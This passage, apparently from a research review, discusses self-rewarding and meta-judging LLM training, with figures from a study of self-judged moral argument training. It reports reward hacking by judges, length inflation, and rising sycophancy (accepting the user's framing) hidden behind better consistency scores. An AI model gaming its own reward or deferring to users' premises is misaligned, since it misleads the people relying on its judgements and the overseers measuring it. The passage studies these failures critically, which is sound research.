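*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that methods that take their reward from the model itself all work by amplifying the model's existing preferences. This helps at first if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the paper's experiments, every such method eventually collapsed, however the researchers adjusted the training settings. The paper reports more promising results for rewards from outside the model that exploit tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding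 one, but this evidence is preliminary.

Real questions also affect one another, because training a network on one question changes the weights it uses for all the others. A wrong answer to one question can therefore lead to wrong answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that this coupling causes the collapse, and tests the idea in simulations and on a small network.

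*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its own reply, rather than a judge's verdict. If a model writes one wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right answer with probability 0.3, the wrong answer earns the higher reward. Guarantees of this kind can show that training will concentrate on the answers to which the model already assigns the most probability, but not that those answers are good.

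### Judging the judgements

Self-rewarding training rewards a model for better answers but not directly for better judging. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that a judge that stops improving limits feedback quality and leads to reward hacking. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model grades its own judgements, and training favours those with higher grades. Applied to Llama 3 8B, the method outperformed self-rewarding training and brought the model's judgements closer to those of people and GPT-4, without additional human feedback.

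Self-judging can work if a bad judgement is easier to recognise than a bad answer. For example, a meta-judge could notice that a verdict contradicts its own explanation without being able to solve the problem.

But a meta-judge can share the judge's mistakes, just as the judge shares the writer's. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers. If a meta-judge catches 80% of those bad verdicts, only 4% of wrong answers get through. If it catches only 30% because it shares most of the judge's mistakes, 14% get through. Someone has to check the meta-judge's grades to find out how many bad verdicts it catches, and a third judge with the same weights would raise the same problem. The meta-judge alone also didn't stop replies from growing longer, so the researchers had to add a separate control on length.

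More levels don't escape the diagonal argument either, because a judge with any finite number of judges above it is still one program.

### More decisive, but no wiser

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue better about moral questions also judges them better. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties as encoded. For each dilemma, a small Gemma model wrote eight arguments from one of five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism. The same model, updated at every training step, compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders. If reversing the order changed the verdict, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned higher rewards, with a penalty for length.

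The researchers then tested the model on questions it hadn't trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

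The model became more decisive. It used words like "must" and "should" more often and stuck to its verdict when the options were swapped. But it also accepted the premises of a question more readily and became slightly worse at interpreting fables. Someone who checked only the consistency of its verdicts would have concluded that its moral judgement had improved.

Training also changed the judge, since it shared the policy's weights. It left 47.3% of pairs of human-written arguments undecided, up from 33.5% before training, mostly because its verdict depended more often on the order of the arguments. On pairs it decided both before and after training, it agreed with people about as often as before. So training made the model more consistent when giving moral verdicts but less consistent when judging arguments, which was how it generated its own rewards.

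The evidence comes from three training runs: the main run, one that used synthetic dilemmas, and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning. Consistency improved in all three and sycophancy didn't fall in any, but the researchers ran each version only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between repeats. No person assessed the trained model's arguments. The model itself scored how often it accepted the user's framing. Scoring by a larger Gemma model also showed an increase, but the rates differed, at 54% before training and 59% after.

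None of the runs trained the model against a fixed judge, so the study can't separate the effects of self-judgement from those of rewarding good arguments in general, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge. Another test suggests that self-judgement isn't necessary for the combination they found. Four selected examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced the original model's rate of verdict changes to 2.1% but raised its acceptance of the user's framing to 29%. The examples may have taught it to give a firm answer, and accepting what the user says is often the easiest way to reach one.
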